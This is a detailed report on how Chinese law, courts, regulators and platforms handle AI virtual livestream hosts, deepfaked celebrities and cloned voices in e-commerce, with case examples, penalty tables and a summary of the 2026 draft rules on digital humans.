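In early November 2025, the actress Wen Zhengrong seemed to be hosting three shopping livestreams at once early in the morning, wearing different clothes and selling different products in each. Some sellers had re-edited old videos of her. Others had run recordings of her real livestreams through AI software that also altered the voice, according to *AI deepfakes spur calls for more control* (Jiang, 2025). An actress who has hosted livestreams is easy to copy because a basic clone needs only about a minute of footage.

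Deepfakes of Wen Zhengrong sold cosmetics, among other things. City News Service's *Deepfakes Are Turning Celebrity Images into Scams; It's Time to Fight Back* reports that Wen entered one of the livestream rooms at three or four in the morning, asked the host, "If you were Wen Zhengrong, who am I?" and was immediately blocked. She had been warning the public since April, and in May a fan reported 18 fakes in one day. Her team once reported about 50 accounts in a day, but some sellers soon returned under new names.

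Douyin said it had removed more than 10,000 videos that faked Wen's face and voice. A deputy president of its parent group denied that the fake livestreams had taken place on Douyin. Both statements could be true, because the denial was about livestreams, not videos. No fine or damages for the Wen fakes seem to have been made public.

A Beijing company made a fake video of Li Zimeng, a news presenter on the state broadcaster CCTV, promoting a fish oil product and claiming medical benefits it didn't have. Consumers complained, and the market regulator in the city's Haidian district took up the case in June 2025. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake TV Host Used in Deceptive Health Product Ads in Beijing* (2025) describes it as Beijing's first case of false advertising with AI. The company paid a fine of 200,000 yuan, but the public didn't hear about the case until October.

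Familiar newsreaders and doctors are useful for selling health products such as fish oil because viewers can't check the claims themselves and may rely on the person making them. In December 2024, fake videos showed Zhang Wenhong, a Shanghai physician who became famous during the pandemic, recommending protein bars. Zhang said complaints to the platform had achieved little because the sellers kept changing accounts.

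Sellers have also used AI to imitate business figures and politicians. Yu Donglai founded a supermarket chain that many Chinese shoppers admire for its service. Douyin banned more than 1,000 accounts that had used AI to imitate him for marketing, and regulators in Quanzhou fined one company 150,000 yuan and confiscated its illegal gains, according to OECD's *Douyin Bans Over 1,000 AI-Generated Fake Accounts Impersonating Yu Donglai* (2025). In Datong, police detained a man who had sold goods with a digital double of Cheng Liwen, who chairs Taiwan's Kuomintang party, according to OECD's *Unauthorized Use of AI-Generated Celebrity Likeness in Livestream Sales Leads to Detention* (2026). The OECD uses AI to write these summaries from news reports, so they are better evidence that a case happened than of its details.

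Victims who sue usually get much less than these fines. CCTV reported that courts typically award less than 10,000 yuan for unauthorised AI use of someone's image. At a hypothetical profit of 20 yuan per jar of face cream, a seller could cover a 10,000 yuan award by selling 500 jars, while a 200,000 yuan fine would take 10,000 jars. The seller also has to be caught first, and Li Ya, a lawyer quoted by Jiang, says that dishonest merchants can open new accounts at will and "face almost no cost".

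### Experts who don't exist

A seller who invents a doctor runs less risk of a complaint than one who copies a real doctor, because the seller hasn't used a real person's face. Shoppers would have to look up the doctor's name or hospital to discover the deception, and few people do that before buying a product such as a knee brace.

In May 2026, Chinese media exposed shopping livestreams that used AI-generated experts to vouch for products. Some sellers falsely described goods as "medical grade". Others put AI-made backgrounds behind the host to suggest the goods came from a particular place or production site. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Experts and Scenes Used in Chinese Livestream E-Commerce Deceive Consumers* (2026) mentions regulatory penalties and "widespread consumer harm", but gives no names, fines or number of buyers.

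The background is an easily overlooked part of the deception. With green-screen footage, a honey seller can put the host in an orchard or a spotless factory at almost no extra cost. Viewers will assume the honey comes from there, even if the host never says so.

There is much less evidence about invented experts than about celebrity fakes. Invented experts may be rarer, or they may be common but go unnoticed.

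### Viewers who think the host is human

Virtual hosts can mislead viewers just by looking human, and viewers in the water cup experiments were often unsure what they were watching. China has required clear labels on AI-generated faces and videos since September 2025, but Jiang reports that some merchants cover the label or put it where viewers are unlikely to look.

People also conceal their use of AI outside shopping. Asia Business Daily's *98,000 Zimeiti Accounts Sanctioned En Masse* describes a spring 2026 crackdown on independent accounts on apps such as WeChat and Weibo. Many of these accounts had tried to attract more views by posting AI-generated videos without saying so.

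The harm to shoppers from unlabelled virtual hosts is hard to measure. Someone who buys an accurately described rice cooker from one at a fair price has lost little or nothing. The harm is greater when the sale depends on the host being a person, as when Ottilie, the beauty host, recommended a cream for its own dry skin. Published penalties solely for hiding that a host is virtual are hard to find.

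A missing AI label counted against the defendant in a related case decided in March 2026. A Beijing court ruled against an internet user who had posted AI-generated videos about a dead livestream host. The videos claimed that the host had relied on pills and alcohol and had to broadcast 15 hours a day. The host's agency sued for damage to its reputation. The court ordered an apology and compensation, and found that the user had not labelled the videos as AI-generated or cited sources, according to China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026). But the main problem was the false claims, and the videos weren't selling anything.

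Doubt about what is real can hurt human performers too. The voice actor Shen Anyu says AI copies of his voice have become so common that some platforms now flag his real voice as machine-made (Metteo, 2026, *China's AI voice clone debate*).

### Voices and faces used without permission

Disputes with employees and performers tend to be better documented, because the two sides know each other and often have a contract. The main question in court has been whether owning a recording entitles a company to make an AI voice from it, and so far courts have ruled that it does not.

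The Beijing Internet Court decided the first such case in April 2024. A voice actor surnamed Yin had recorded audiobooks for a media company. That company gave recordings to a software company, which used them to make a synthetic voice that other businesses could buy. Yin found out after hearing the voice in other people's videos.

The court held that the law protects an AI-generated voice if the public, or people in the relevant field, can connect its tone, intonation and way of speaking with a particular person. Copyright in the audiobooks did not include permission to clone the voice. Yin won 250,000 yuan, according to *配音演员三石史泽鲲马正阳联手维权，AI克隆声线接广告被判赔25万后为何仍在泛滥？*, a post by 机型调校攻略集 (2026) on the news portal Sina.

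A district court in Hangzhou applied similar reasoning in 2026 to a case much closer to the livestream business. Zhou joined a culture and technology company in April 2022 as a "virtual artist", working on livestreams and videos. The contract gave the company the intellectual property in that work. In August 2023 the company asked Zhou to record material for a voice and AI training project, saying it urgently needed the recordings for internal tests. Zhou asked about a contract and a fee but never got a clear answer.

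Zhou left the company in September 2024 and soon afterwards found that it was using an AI version of Zhou's voice for one of its characters. The character appeared in livestreams, shopping centre displays and items on the gaming platform Steam, according to *离职员工的声音被AI化用于虚拟角色配音* in the Hangzhou newspaper 每日商报 (2026). The company argued that it owned the recordings.

The court found that ordinary listeners could still recognise Zhou. The judges distinguished rights in a recording from a person's rights in their own voice, which the contract hadn't transferred (华西都市报, 2026, *离职员工被前公司AI“偷声”合法使用还是人格权侵权？*). The earlier discussions about a fee also weakened the company's case, because they showed it knew it needed separate permission. The court ordered the company to stop, apologise in writing and pay 20,000 yuan, a fifth of what Zhou had asked for. Neither side appealed.

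An employee's consent to appear in ordinary sales videos can also expire. A woman in Shenzhen left her job in June 2023, and for almost a year and a half her former employer kept using a sales video that showed her. The Longgang District Court accepted that she had agreed to the video while employed, but the two sides had set no time limit, so it decided that her permission ended with the job. Nandu N Video (南都N视频, 2026) reports in *公司未经同意用离职员工肖像打广告？法院判了* that the court ordered compensation and an apology on the shop's home page for at least 30 days.

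That case did not involve AI, but the same reasoning could reach the rice cooker company. If it cloned an employee for its night broadcasts without agreeing on a time limit, it might have to retire the virtual host when the employee resigned.

Companies have also had their digital humans copied. In 2023 the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled in a case over Ada, a digital human that the technology company Mofa had made with a motion-capture performer. Another company took videos of Ada, replaced the branding and used them on Douyin to promote its own courses. Ada had no rights of its own, so the court decided the case on Mofa's rights. It treated Ada's appearance as a work of art, found copyright infringement and false advertising, and awarded Mofa 120,000 yuan.

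Courts are also hearing claims over copied faces in short dramas. Cao (2026) reports in *Beijing Internet Court sides with actress in AI dispute* that the court ordered two companies to apologise to an actress and compensate her after her face appeared on a character she hadn't played. One of the companies ran a video platform that carried the drama. In November 2026 another Beijing court was due to hear a similar claim by the actress Zhao Liying against companies including Douyin's operator.

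In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, issued guidelines that bar anyone from creating or distributing a recognisable digital copy of another person's face or voice without consent, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). The copy doesn't have to be exact. A lawyer quoted by Li (2026), in *Chinese actress Zhao Liying's lawsuit spotlights AI misuse*, says that viewers' comments under a video can help show that the public recognised the person.

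A famous voice actor can meet that test more easily than an unknown employee. Thousands of strangers might recognise Yin, but perhaps only friends and colleagues would recognise the woman from the rice cooker company. The Beijing court's reference to people in the relevant field helps performers more than it would help her.

Lawsuits haven't stopped the copying. In August 2026, dozens of voice actors accused Tmall and several makers of animations and short dramas of using AI copies of their voices without permission, some of them in advertisements, according to the Sina post. These claims are unproven. AI voices in advertisements can also be legitimate. Mizai, who hosts a true-crime podcast, licensed her voice, and copies of it now advertise frying pans and dresses on Douyin. She told Li (2026), in *As AIGC voices become common, what remains uniquely human?*, that she sees the copy as "a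 clone of my voice doing its own job".

Some performers never dispute how their digital double is used because they have already signed away all the rights. *从吴启华到王祖贤，AI肖像授权这门生意没那么简单* (Huxiu, 2026) reports that famous actors can negotiate where and for how long a company uses their double, but extras often sell the rights cheaply in a single package. A court that asks whether the performer agreed may not be much help to someone who accepted a small fee for every future use.

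### A case about a human host

The Supreme People's Court published five cases on digital marketing and online platforms in August 2026. None is reported to involve a digital human. The most relevant one concerns a livestreaming company with nearly 30 million followers. One of its hosts said on air that a Chongqing distillery's liquor contained edible alcohol and wasn't traditionally fermented.

The company argued that the host had been answering viewers' questions spontaneously. The court still found commercial defamation and ordered the company to pay 300,000 yuan, according to China Daily's *SPC urges regulation of digital marketing* (2026). A seller whose virtual host makes up an answer about a competitor would probably want to use the same defence. But if a company is responsible for what a human host says spontaneously, it is hard to see why it should not be responsible for software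 that it chose and set up.

### How common are these harms?

Most of the available numbers come from campaigns against fake accounts and undisclosed AI content:

| Announced | What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Douyin accounts that imitated Yu Donglai | Over 1,000 |
| November 2025 | Creator accounts that Douyin acted against for impersonation | 11,000 |
| November 2025 | Products that Douyin took down in the same campaign | Over 6,700 |
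| November 2025 | Fake Wen Zhengrong videos that Douyin removed | Over 10,000 |
| November 2025 | Impersonation accounts punished, according to the CAC | Over 11,000 |
| November 2025 | Illegal items removed, according to the CAC | Over 8,700 |
| May 2026 | Independent accounts sanctioned, many for hiding AI use | 98,000 |

These figures shouldn't be added together. *China moves against AI-generated misleading marketing content* (Jiang, 2025) explains that the CAC had told platforms to run their own campaigns, so its 11,000 accounts may be mostly the same ones that Douyin had announced a week earlier. The CAC's total of 8,700 removed items is also smaller than Douyin's total for Wen alone, so the two must have counted different things or covered different periods.

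The number of accounts is also a poor guide to the number of sellers, since one merchant can open dozens. A banned seller who opens a new account and loses that one too is counted twice. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration removed over 8’700 illegal items* (2025) lists "Nana's Good Things Alliance" and "Global Skincare and Makeup Selection" among the CAC's examples of punished accounts. These sound more like disposable shop names than established brands.

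A platform's total may also rise because it is looking harder for fakes, even if sellers are behaving exactly as before. At its best reported pace of 50 accounts a day, Wen's team would have needed 200 days to report 10,000 accounts. Douyin's 10,000 were videos, and an account can post many of them, but a platform can still find fakes far faster than a victim can.

The CAC's totals for AI misuse are much larger, but they cover far more than shopping. One campaign removed over 14,000 AI products and more than 6 million pieces of illegal information. SAMR also began a six-month campaign against illegal internet advertising in spring 2026, with AI misuse among its targets. Complaint totals for digital humans don't seem to be public, and neither do figures for refunds or losses.

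Some fakes will never be counted, because newer software can blend features from several faces into a new one, leaving no single original to compare it with. Jiang (2026), in *AI face blending makes it harder to trace unauthorized use, expert warns*, describes a video character that looked and sounded so much like the actor Peng Yuchang that his studio demanded an end to it. A blend that reminds viewers of no one would be much harder to detect.

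### The official case for new rules

When the CAC published its draft in April 2026, experts from state bodies explained in the press why digital humans needed their own rules. Du Cuilan, deputy director of China's national computer emergency response centre, called digital humans "highly deceptive and realistic" and warned that people could use them to "maliciously induce consumption", as quoted in Biometric Update's *China’s draft rules on AI ‘virtual humans’ target biometric deepfakes*. Du was particularly worried about digital humans that see patients or recommend shares, where a mistake could harm people's health or lose them their savings.

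Li Qiangzhi, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, argued that digital humans influence people in ways they don't notice, and can therefore be far more effective than traditional advertising at pushing them to buy. Wang Meiying (王美莹, 2026) presents this argument in *数字虚拟人治理有了可行性前瞻性方案*, a report for the newspaper Guangming Daily, but gives no measurements to support it.

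The results from the Tmall fashion shop don't support such a strong claim about ordinary virtual hosts, although the water cup experiments partly support the point about unnoticed influence. Li's argument is more convincing for a fake Wen Zhengrong, because viewers who have trusted the real actress for years may extend that trust to a stranger's sales pitch.

Li also warned that because so many companies take part in making and showing a digital human, none of them may be held responsible. For example, one company recorded Yin's voice, another turned the recordings into a product, and others used it. With a fake celebrity, the seller, the maker of the editing software and the platform can each say that someone else should have checked for permission.

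In Yin's case, the court could reach a judgment despite the long chain of companies because it could identify them and work out what each had done. That is much harder when the seller is an anonymous account that disappears overnight. Holding platforms and toolmakers responsible would help most with those sellers, because the platform or software company remains after the account is gone.

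## What rules already apply to virtual hosts and advertising avatars?

A shop in China may use a virtual host if it labels the host throughout the broadcast and has permission to use any real person's face or voice. It must also follow the advertising and consumer rules that apply to shops with human hosts. No law on digital humans is in force yet, so these duties come from half a dozen general laws and regulations. Shopping platforms add their own conditions, and WeChat Channels has tried to keep virtual hosts out altogether.

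### The livestream measures

The most direct rules are in the livestream e-commerce measures that SAMR and the CAC issued on 18 December 2025, which took effect on 1 February 2026. *China Stiffens Oversight of USD644 Billion Livestream E-Commerce Sector* (Zhang, 2026) describes the measures as the first to regulate AI-generated hosts in livestream shopping.

In May 2026, some foreign brands read about new "livestream advertising regulations" in China Briefing's *China Livestream Advertising* (2026). The article is about the same measures, mainly Article 35, which explains when a livestream counts as advertising. There is no separate advertising regulation. The article also dates the measures to January 2025, almost a year too early.

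Article 37 covers virtual hosts. An operator that sells with human images or video generated by "artificial intelligence and other technologies" must label them and keep reminding viewers that they are generated, so one announcement at the start isn't enough. *直播带货新规* (深圳新闻网, 2026) reports that Shenzhen's market regulator gave the wording as "this content is AI-generated" in a public question-and-answer session. The measures set no size or position for the label and refer to the national labelling rules instead.

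Article 37 also makes the livestream operator that manages or uses a virtual host responsible for legal violations involving it, unless another law provides otherwise. If the rice cooker company's host offers a five-year warranty that doesn't exist, the company is responsible, even if a supplier's language model generated the claim. The company could still try to recover its losses from the supplier under their contract.

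李, 倪 and colleagues (2026) explain in a legal commentary that sellers who broadcast through a WeChat group, a mini-program or their own app are also operators, so moving to a more private channel doesn't exempt them from the rules.

Article 34 bans misleading claims about matters such as a product's quality, sales or customer reviews. It also bans using AI to make up commercial information or to impersonate someone in a sales pitch. A label probably wouldn't protect a seller who used a fake Wen Zhengrong, because viewers could still believe that the actress had approved the goods.

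Article 17 requires platforms to take effective measures against the same kinds of AI deception. When regulators report an offender, the platform must act, for example by reducing the seller's traffic, suspending the broadcast or closing the account. It must also try to stop blacklisted sellers from returning under new names, which is how several of Wen's imitators kept operating.

The penalties vary a good deal:

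| Breach | Who is liable | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No continuous AI label | Operator | An order to correct it, then 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if the operator refuses or the case is serious |
| Misleading claims or AI impersonation | Operator or human host | Fines under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law or, for false advertising, the Advertising Law |
| No effective measures against AI deception | Platform | An order to correct it, then 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if the platform refuses or the case is serious |

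SAMR imposes these penalties. The CAC can also act on all three breaches. If no higher law sets a penalty, it may suspend the service as well as impose a fine.

A seller who forgets the label but adds it when told to will usually pay no fine. This may be one reason why published fines solely for hiding that a host is virtual are hard to find. False claims are riskier. The company that faked the newsreader Li Zimeng paid 200,000 yuan under the Advertising Law, twice the maximum for a missing label. That maximum, 100,000 yuan, is trivial for a large platform, so the threat of suspension probably matters more.

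Some of the measures fit virtual hosts badly. The operator must send the platform the host's verified identity before each broadcast and correct the host's mistakes immediately during it. But the measures define a host as a natural person. They don't specify whose identity to send when software controls the figure, or whether an unseen performer in a motion-capture suit counts as the host.

Other duties apply whether the host is human or virtual. The operator has to review the sales talk, set and props in advance, which is easy with a fixed script but much harder when a language model writes the answers live. It also has to manage viewers' comments in real time. The measures don't specify whether a person must do this or an automatic filter is enough, so running a virtual host unattended overnight carries some legal risk.

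Platforms must keep the video, comments and order details for at least three years, so there should be a record if a dispute follows. A shopper who remembers the made-up five-year warranty can therefore ask for proof, and the company can't easily deny that its host offered it.

### Labels on screen and in the file

Advertising avatars usually appear in recorded videos or posters, which the livestream measures often don't cover. The general labelling measures, in force since September 2025, apply to this material if AI made it.

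The existing rules require two kinds of label. One is a caption, symbol or sound that viewers can notice. The other is in the file's metadata, the information stored with a picture or video. According to Han Kun, this label includes the name or code of the service that generated the content and a number for the content. If an agency crops the caption out of an advertisement, the metadata may still show which service generated the advertisement. But metadata is easy to lose, for example when someone films the screen or converts the file.

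The measures also require app stores and other platforms to check, when they review an app, whether it can generate AI content and whether it has the required labels.

The checks don't seem to stop people from making unlabelled videos. Cover News reporter Song Xiao tested a popular video tool while reporting *AI“演员”方桃子被罚的背后* (宋潇, 2026). Song could choose at export whether to keep or hide the "AI-generated" label, and hiding it cost extra.

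That option may be legal. Under the labelling measures, a service may provide a file without the visible label at a user's request, as long as the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the service keeps a record. The seller must then add a label before publishing the video, but a dishonest seller can pay for the file and publish it without one.

The deep synthesis provisions, in force since January 2023, cover services that generate virtual figures, swap faces or imitate voices. They apply both to the company offering the service and to the one supplying the technology. Services likely to confuse people need a clear AI notice. Companies whose tools edit a face or voice must also ask for separate consent, meaning consent given specifically for that use.

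Any of these companies whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also register its algorithms with the CAC and carry out a safety assessment. Huang warns retailers that local CAC offices interpret this condition loosely, so it could apply even to selling rice cookers. Suppliers that generate text, pictures or video for the public may need a second filing under the generative AI measures of August 2023.

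A shop that rents a virtual host and broadcasts on a large platform can rely partly on the platform's and supplier's paperwork, though Huang advises checking it. A shop that puts the host on its own website or app has to do more itself, and may also need a telecommunications licence if it lets customers make their own digital humans there.

The main uncertainty is whether the rules cover figures made without AI. For example, a performer might use motion capture to control a cartoon tiger that artists drew entirely by hand. The labelling measures cover AI-generated content, so they probably don't apply. Article 37 of the livestream measures might, because it includes the words "and other technologies", but it isn't clear how broadly regulators would interpret them.

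### Permission for a face and a voice

Under the Civil Code, nobody may make, use or publish another person's likeness without consent, with a few exceptions such as news reporting. Article 1019 specifically bans forging a likeness with information technology. Article 1023 gives similar protection to voices like those of Yin and Zhou.

The Code also requires courts to interpret unclear licence clauses about the use of a person's likeness in the source person's favour. If the licence has no time limit, either side can end it at any time with reasonable notice. If it has one, the source person can still end it early for a good reason, but may have to pay compensation.

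The rice cooker company would therefore be unwise to clone its employee just because the employment contract mentions "promotional materials". Celebrity contracts need equally careful wording. Huang warns that an endorsement contract doesn't automatically allow a brand to build and run a digital double of the star. The brand should agree on where the double can appear, for how long and for which products. It should also settle whether the supplier may retrain the model and what happens to old videos when the contract ends.

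The Personal Information Protection Law also requires companies to get separate consent to process biometric information, which it treats as sensitive. An ordinary photograph isn't always biometric information, but Huang thinks that collecting facial features, voice data and movements to train a digital human very probably counts as processing sensitive information. This separate consent has to come from the performer, but agencies often sign on the performer's behalf.

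People can also withdraw this consent. The company must then delete the data or, if deletion is technically difficult, stop using it for anything except secure storage. Deletion is harder with a virtual host, because the employee's face is part of a trained model as well as stored videos. A company that can't remove the face from the model would, at the least, have to take the host off air.

Article 33 of the Advertising Law also requires an advertiser to get written consent before using someone's name or image in an advertisement. A company could collect all these permissions at one signing, with the consent for biometric data on a separate page.

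### Who is the endorser when the figure isn't a person?

The Advertising Law defines an endorser as a person or organisation, other than the advertiser, that recommends a product in its own name or image. Endorsers must have used what they recommend and can share liability for a false advertisement. An invented figure is neither a person nor an organisation, and it can't use the products it recommends.

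Existing rules are easier to apply to a digital double of a real person. Zhu Wei, a law professor and member of the China Advertising Association's legal and ethics committee, told Cover News that an authorised double is essentially the same as an ordinary endorsement, and that the real person can be held responsible. On that view, Luo Yonghao should try a product before his double recommends it.

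The livestream measures support this reading. Under Article 35, a broadcast generally counts as advertising when a natural person "with a certain influence", other than the seller, recommends goods in their own name or image. Luo's double uses Luo's image. The measures don't define "a certain influence", but China Briefing advises brands to assume the phrase covers most professional hosts.

A harder case reached regulators in 2026, involving Fang Taozi, the invented heroine of an AI-made short drama, who gained more than 400,000 followers in 30 days. Her makers quoted 168,000 to 258,000 yuan per advertisement, depending on length. Her first advertisement was for coloured contact lenses, which she claimed to have worn comfortably all day.

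On 13 November, the market regulator in Guangzhou's Panyu district imposed a fine of 68,288 yuan on the company behind her. That is about 40% of the list price for her shortest advertisement, though the fee the company actually received isn't public.

The regulator found that the company had made up the effects of using the product. Contact lenses also belong to China's most strictly controlled class of medical devices. Their advertisements generally need advance approval and can't use endorsers. The regulator could therefore punish the company without deciding whether an invented woman can be an endorser.

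Lawyers disagree about whether digital humans can endorse products. *AI医生形象带货卖药 责任谁来担* (中国妇女网, 2026) reports the view of Zhi Zhenfeng, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, that a wholly invented digital human can't endorse anything because it can't try the product. Zhu replies, in effect, that the Advertising Law predates AI digital humans, so its requirement that endorsers use the product shouldn't automatically rule them out. Li Yunkai, a lawyer at the firm Tian Yuan, also thinks AI figures may appear in advertisements, with tighter limits for products such as medical devices.

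Zhi and Li disagree less than it seems. Zhi objects to a figure vouching for a product from experience, and Li also thinks an AI figure should avoid anything resembling a personal recommendation. An avatar that tells viewers a rice cooker holds three litres is presenting a fact, but if it claims to cook congee in it every morning, it is inventing an experience. The advertiser could then face a penalty for false advertising, whichever lawyer is right about the word "endorser". Ottilie's story about her dry skin would carry the same risk.

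An injured buyer may have one fewer person to claim against when an advertisement uses an invented face. A human endorser of a product that affects people's health can be liable together with the advertiser, but with an invented endorser, the buyer can look only to the companies that made, published and paid for the advertisement. Li Huaisheng, a law professor quoted by 中国妇女网, would hold the advertiser responsible for the advertisement's truth, and the publisher and avatar maker responsible for checking its content.

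Zhi points out that labelling an avatar removes only the liability for not labelling it. The seller is still responsible if the claims are false or the goods are fake.

The Fang Taozi advertisement had another problem: it continued the drama's story. Li Yunkai warns that viewers might have mistaken it for part of the plot, or for the character's own recommendation, if it wasn't clearly marked as an advertisement. Virtual personas carry the same risk, since their appeal depends on followers wanting to know what happens next.

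Sales talk from a livestream can also become advertising when it is reused. If a shop posts a clip of its virtual host's livestream to promote the product, Article 35 generally treats the clip as a commercial advertisement. Text summaries and highlights can count too. The shop should therefore check the clip against the Advertising Law, even if it has already checked the livestream script.

### AI companions

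The rules on human-like AI interaction, in force since 15 July 2026, target AI companions such as virtual friends or partners. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the services they expressly exclude, including customer service, question-and-answer tools and work assistants, as long as these involve no continuing emotional interaction.

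Most virtual hosts should fall outside the rules as well. Shopping hosts aren't among the listed examples, but a host that answers a question about delivery and moves on to the next viewer is unlikely to count as a companion. An avatar in a recorded advertisement is also unlikely to count, because it can't interact with anyone.

A virtual persona could become subject to further rules if its owner adds a chatbot that talks to followers every day, remembers their troubles and comforts them. The provider would need a safety assessment before launch and another on reaching a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. It would have to tell users they are talking to AI and give those who seem too dependent a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. It could not offer minors a virtual partner or family member.

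One rule especially relevant to selling bars providers from using emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. A persona that persuaded a lonely follower to spend a month's wages on supplements might well break this rule. Fines normally run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and can reach 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm.

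The rules wouldn't cover every emotional sales trick. Cover News describes an AI-made boy called Xiaohai, who tearfully asked viewers for one last order to complete a selling contest. Viewers of a recorded plea like that have no continuing relationship with the character, so regulators would have to rely on the ban on false advertising, or on Article 34 if the boy appeared in a livestream.

### What the platforms allow

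A legal virtual host still needs a platform that will carry it. The main platforms have made different choices:

| Platform | Virtual hosts in shopping broadcasts | Main condition or penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Taobao | Allowed since August 2024 | The host must go through a certification scheme |
| Douyin | Allowed, unless the broadcast is entirely AI-generated | The seller must disclose the digital host |
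| WeChat Channels | Proposed ban published in June 2024 | Less exposure, and limits on selling for serious violations |
| Kuaishou | Current position unclear | Unclear |

In May 2023, Douyin required a real person to drive a virtual figure's live interaction with viewers. Software that answers comments through a language model with nobody present may be acceptable on one platform and break the rules on another. Sellers on Douyin would be safer with an operator who can take over.

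WeChat Channels has been the strictest platform. Le reports in *Tencent’s WeChat breaks ranks to ban digital influencers in live streaming* that its 2024 draft rules banned livestream hosts made with AI, plug-ins or similar software. The rules also banned selling virtual human software or teaching people to use it. People familiar with the matter told Le that Tencent wanted more hosts to talk with viewers in real time. China's other leading livestreaming platforms allowed AI avatars then.

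It is harder to tell how WeChat Channels would now treat a clearly labelled virtual host. In October 2026 it began a campaign against staged livestreams, and the listed offences include using fake footage to pass as a live broadcast by a real person, according to 每经网's *微信视频号开展直播剧本炒作专项治理* (2026). The notice doesn't lift the earlier ban, so a label may not protect a seller, even though this wording is aimed at deception and a prominently labelled host isn't pretending to be human.

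Possible penalties range from a warning and fewer recommendations to a permanent ban. 每经网's *部分直播间虚构商品热销、限时抢购等氛围，微信视频号回应* (2026) reports that in December, WeChat Channels threatened similar measures against sellers who add fake official badges or false "selling fast" notices to the screen. WeChat's notice cites two sets of rules now in force, one for the platform in general and one for livestream conduct. Virtual host software often lets sellers place text and pictures over the video, so sellers who use it could easily break these rules.

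The rules for recorded videos seem less strict. *视频号AI短视频带货是否真实可靠？* (2026), a user's post on Sina, describes a WeChat Channels rule that permits AI presenters in short shopping videos if the seller labels them. The post is a weak source, so sellers should check the platform's own text before relying on it.

Tencent's rules on copies of famous people are much clearer. In a notice of 19 October 2026, the company reported closing 78 accounts, temporarily silencing another 72 and removing more than 4,800 items, but it didn't specify which of its services were involved. Tencent bans AI copies of a celebrity's face or voice, and altered versions that still closely resemble the person. Sellers also can't describe goods as a star's recommendation or "the same as" the star's own without permission. Offenders lose the right to sell, and Tencent will pass evidence of suspected crimes to the authorities.

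Persona accounts face their own restrictions. In February 2026, the lifestyle app Xiaohongshu announced that it would limit the reach of AI content that creators hadn't labelled (Dou, 2026, *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash*). An account that depends on sponsorship could lose more money from a smaller audience than from a fine.

WeChat went further in April. *WeChat Bans AI-Generated Posts as Human Content Creators Get Pushed Aside* (Zheng, 2026) reports that the platform opposes content made entirely by automated programs but still supports creators who use tools to help with their work. This would presumably allow Jin Yu, the comedian who performs through an avatar, but probably not a system that writes, produces and uploads videos without human involvement.

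### Local standards

Several local governments are adding guidance. *五类主体纳入监管 江西发布直播带货“合规说明书”* (江西日报, 2026) reports that Jiangxi province's market regulator has issued livestream marketing guidelines that take effect on 25 December 2026. The guidelines repeat the duty to label AI hosts continuously and require consent from anyone whose likeness a virtual figure uses. Hosts who endorse goods in their own image are liable as endorsers.

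A misleading livestream background can also lead to penalties. Regulators in Jingdezhen, a Jiangxi city famous for porcelain, took 287,200 yuan in fines and confiscated income from a company that had used the city's name in its livestream background, account profile and video tags to sell tableware from elsewhere. The case didn't involve AI, but a computer-made background carries the same risk.

Shanghai's voluntary standard, DB31/T 1711-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires a prominent, continuous label for virtual hosts and bans impersonation, which adds little to national law. Its general targets are more specific. Product selectors need at least three years of quality inspection experience, and sellers should resolve complaints within 48 hours, according to 星島日報's *上海推出全國首個電商直播品質標準* (2026).

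The standard also allows hosts to spend at most half of the total broadcast time urging viewers to order. This is unusually easy to check with a scripted virtual host, because the seller can count the lines in advance and cut some of the countdowns, whereas a human host may urge viewers more than planned.

Beijing's police have proposed a draft security standard specifically for digital humans. It would require explicit consent before anyone collects a person's face, voice or movements. Virtual hosts would have to carry the words "digital human", and their output would need a hidden marker that survives compression, cropping and visual noise, making it harder to remove than ordinary metadata.

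When a digital human goes out of service, its operator would have to permanently erase the related data, keep a record of the deletion and test that nobody could recover the data. That would protect departing employees more than a promise to stop using their faces. The draft has sections for government services, finance, education, social entertainment and medical assistance, but none for shopping.

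## What would the draft require?

A shop with a virtual host would have to show the words "digital human" for the whole broadcast. It would need separate consent from anyone whose face or voice it copied, and would have to use both software and people to check what the host says. The company that supplied the host would have much the same duties, and the platform would also be responsible for the label. Fines would range from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan, but a seller who corrected a minor violation promptly would probably get only a warning.

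The draft has 27 articles in five chapters, according to the Huanqiu news report *网信办拟出台新规 全流程规范数字虚拟人服务*. Most of the duties that affect commerce are in the second chapter, on people's rights, and the third, on how to run a service.

### Who has which duties?

The CAC sorts companies by what they do with a digital human. Suppose the rice cooker company rents its host from an online supplier and broadcasts on Douyin. Using the definitions that Huang and CTILS give, the roles would look like this:

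| Role | In the rice cooker example | Others in the same role |
|---|---|---|
| Service provider | The supplier whose online tool makes the host | A retailer that lets customers create their own digital humans |
| Technical supporter | The company that sells the supplier its synthetic voices | Developers of AI models and motion-capture systems, and cloud companies |
| Service user | The rice cooker company | Agencies, dealers and marketing firms that publish content with a digital human |
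| Distribution platform | Douyin | JD, Tmall, WeChat Channels and Xiaohongshu |

The employee whose face the company copied is the source person and has rights under the draft. Shoppers aren't "service users" (服务使用者), although the English term sounds as if it includes them. Huang uses a different Chinese word for them, 用户.

A company can have more than one role. JD makes virtual hosts, gives them to merchants and carries the broadcasts, so it would be both a service provider and a distribution platform. It can also be hard to tell a provider from a user. CTILS counts businesses that deploy virtual customer service staff as providers. On that reading, the rice cooker company is a service user while its virtual host sells on Douyin, but becomes a provider if it uses the same figure to answer warranty questions in its own app.

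The distinction matters less than it might, because the two roles share most of their duties:

| Duty | Article | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate consent for modelling | 7 | Any organisation or individual that uses the person's sensitive information |
| "Digital human" label | 13 | Providers, users and platforms |
| Lawful and secure handling of data | 14 | Providers and users |
| Risk monitoring, content review and logs | 15 | Providers and users |
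| Algorithm filing | 21 | Providers and technical supporters whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people |

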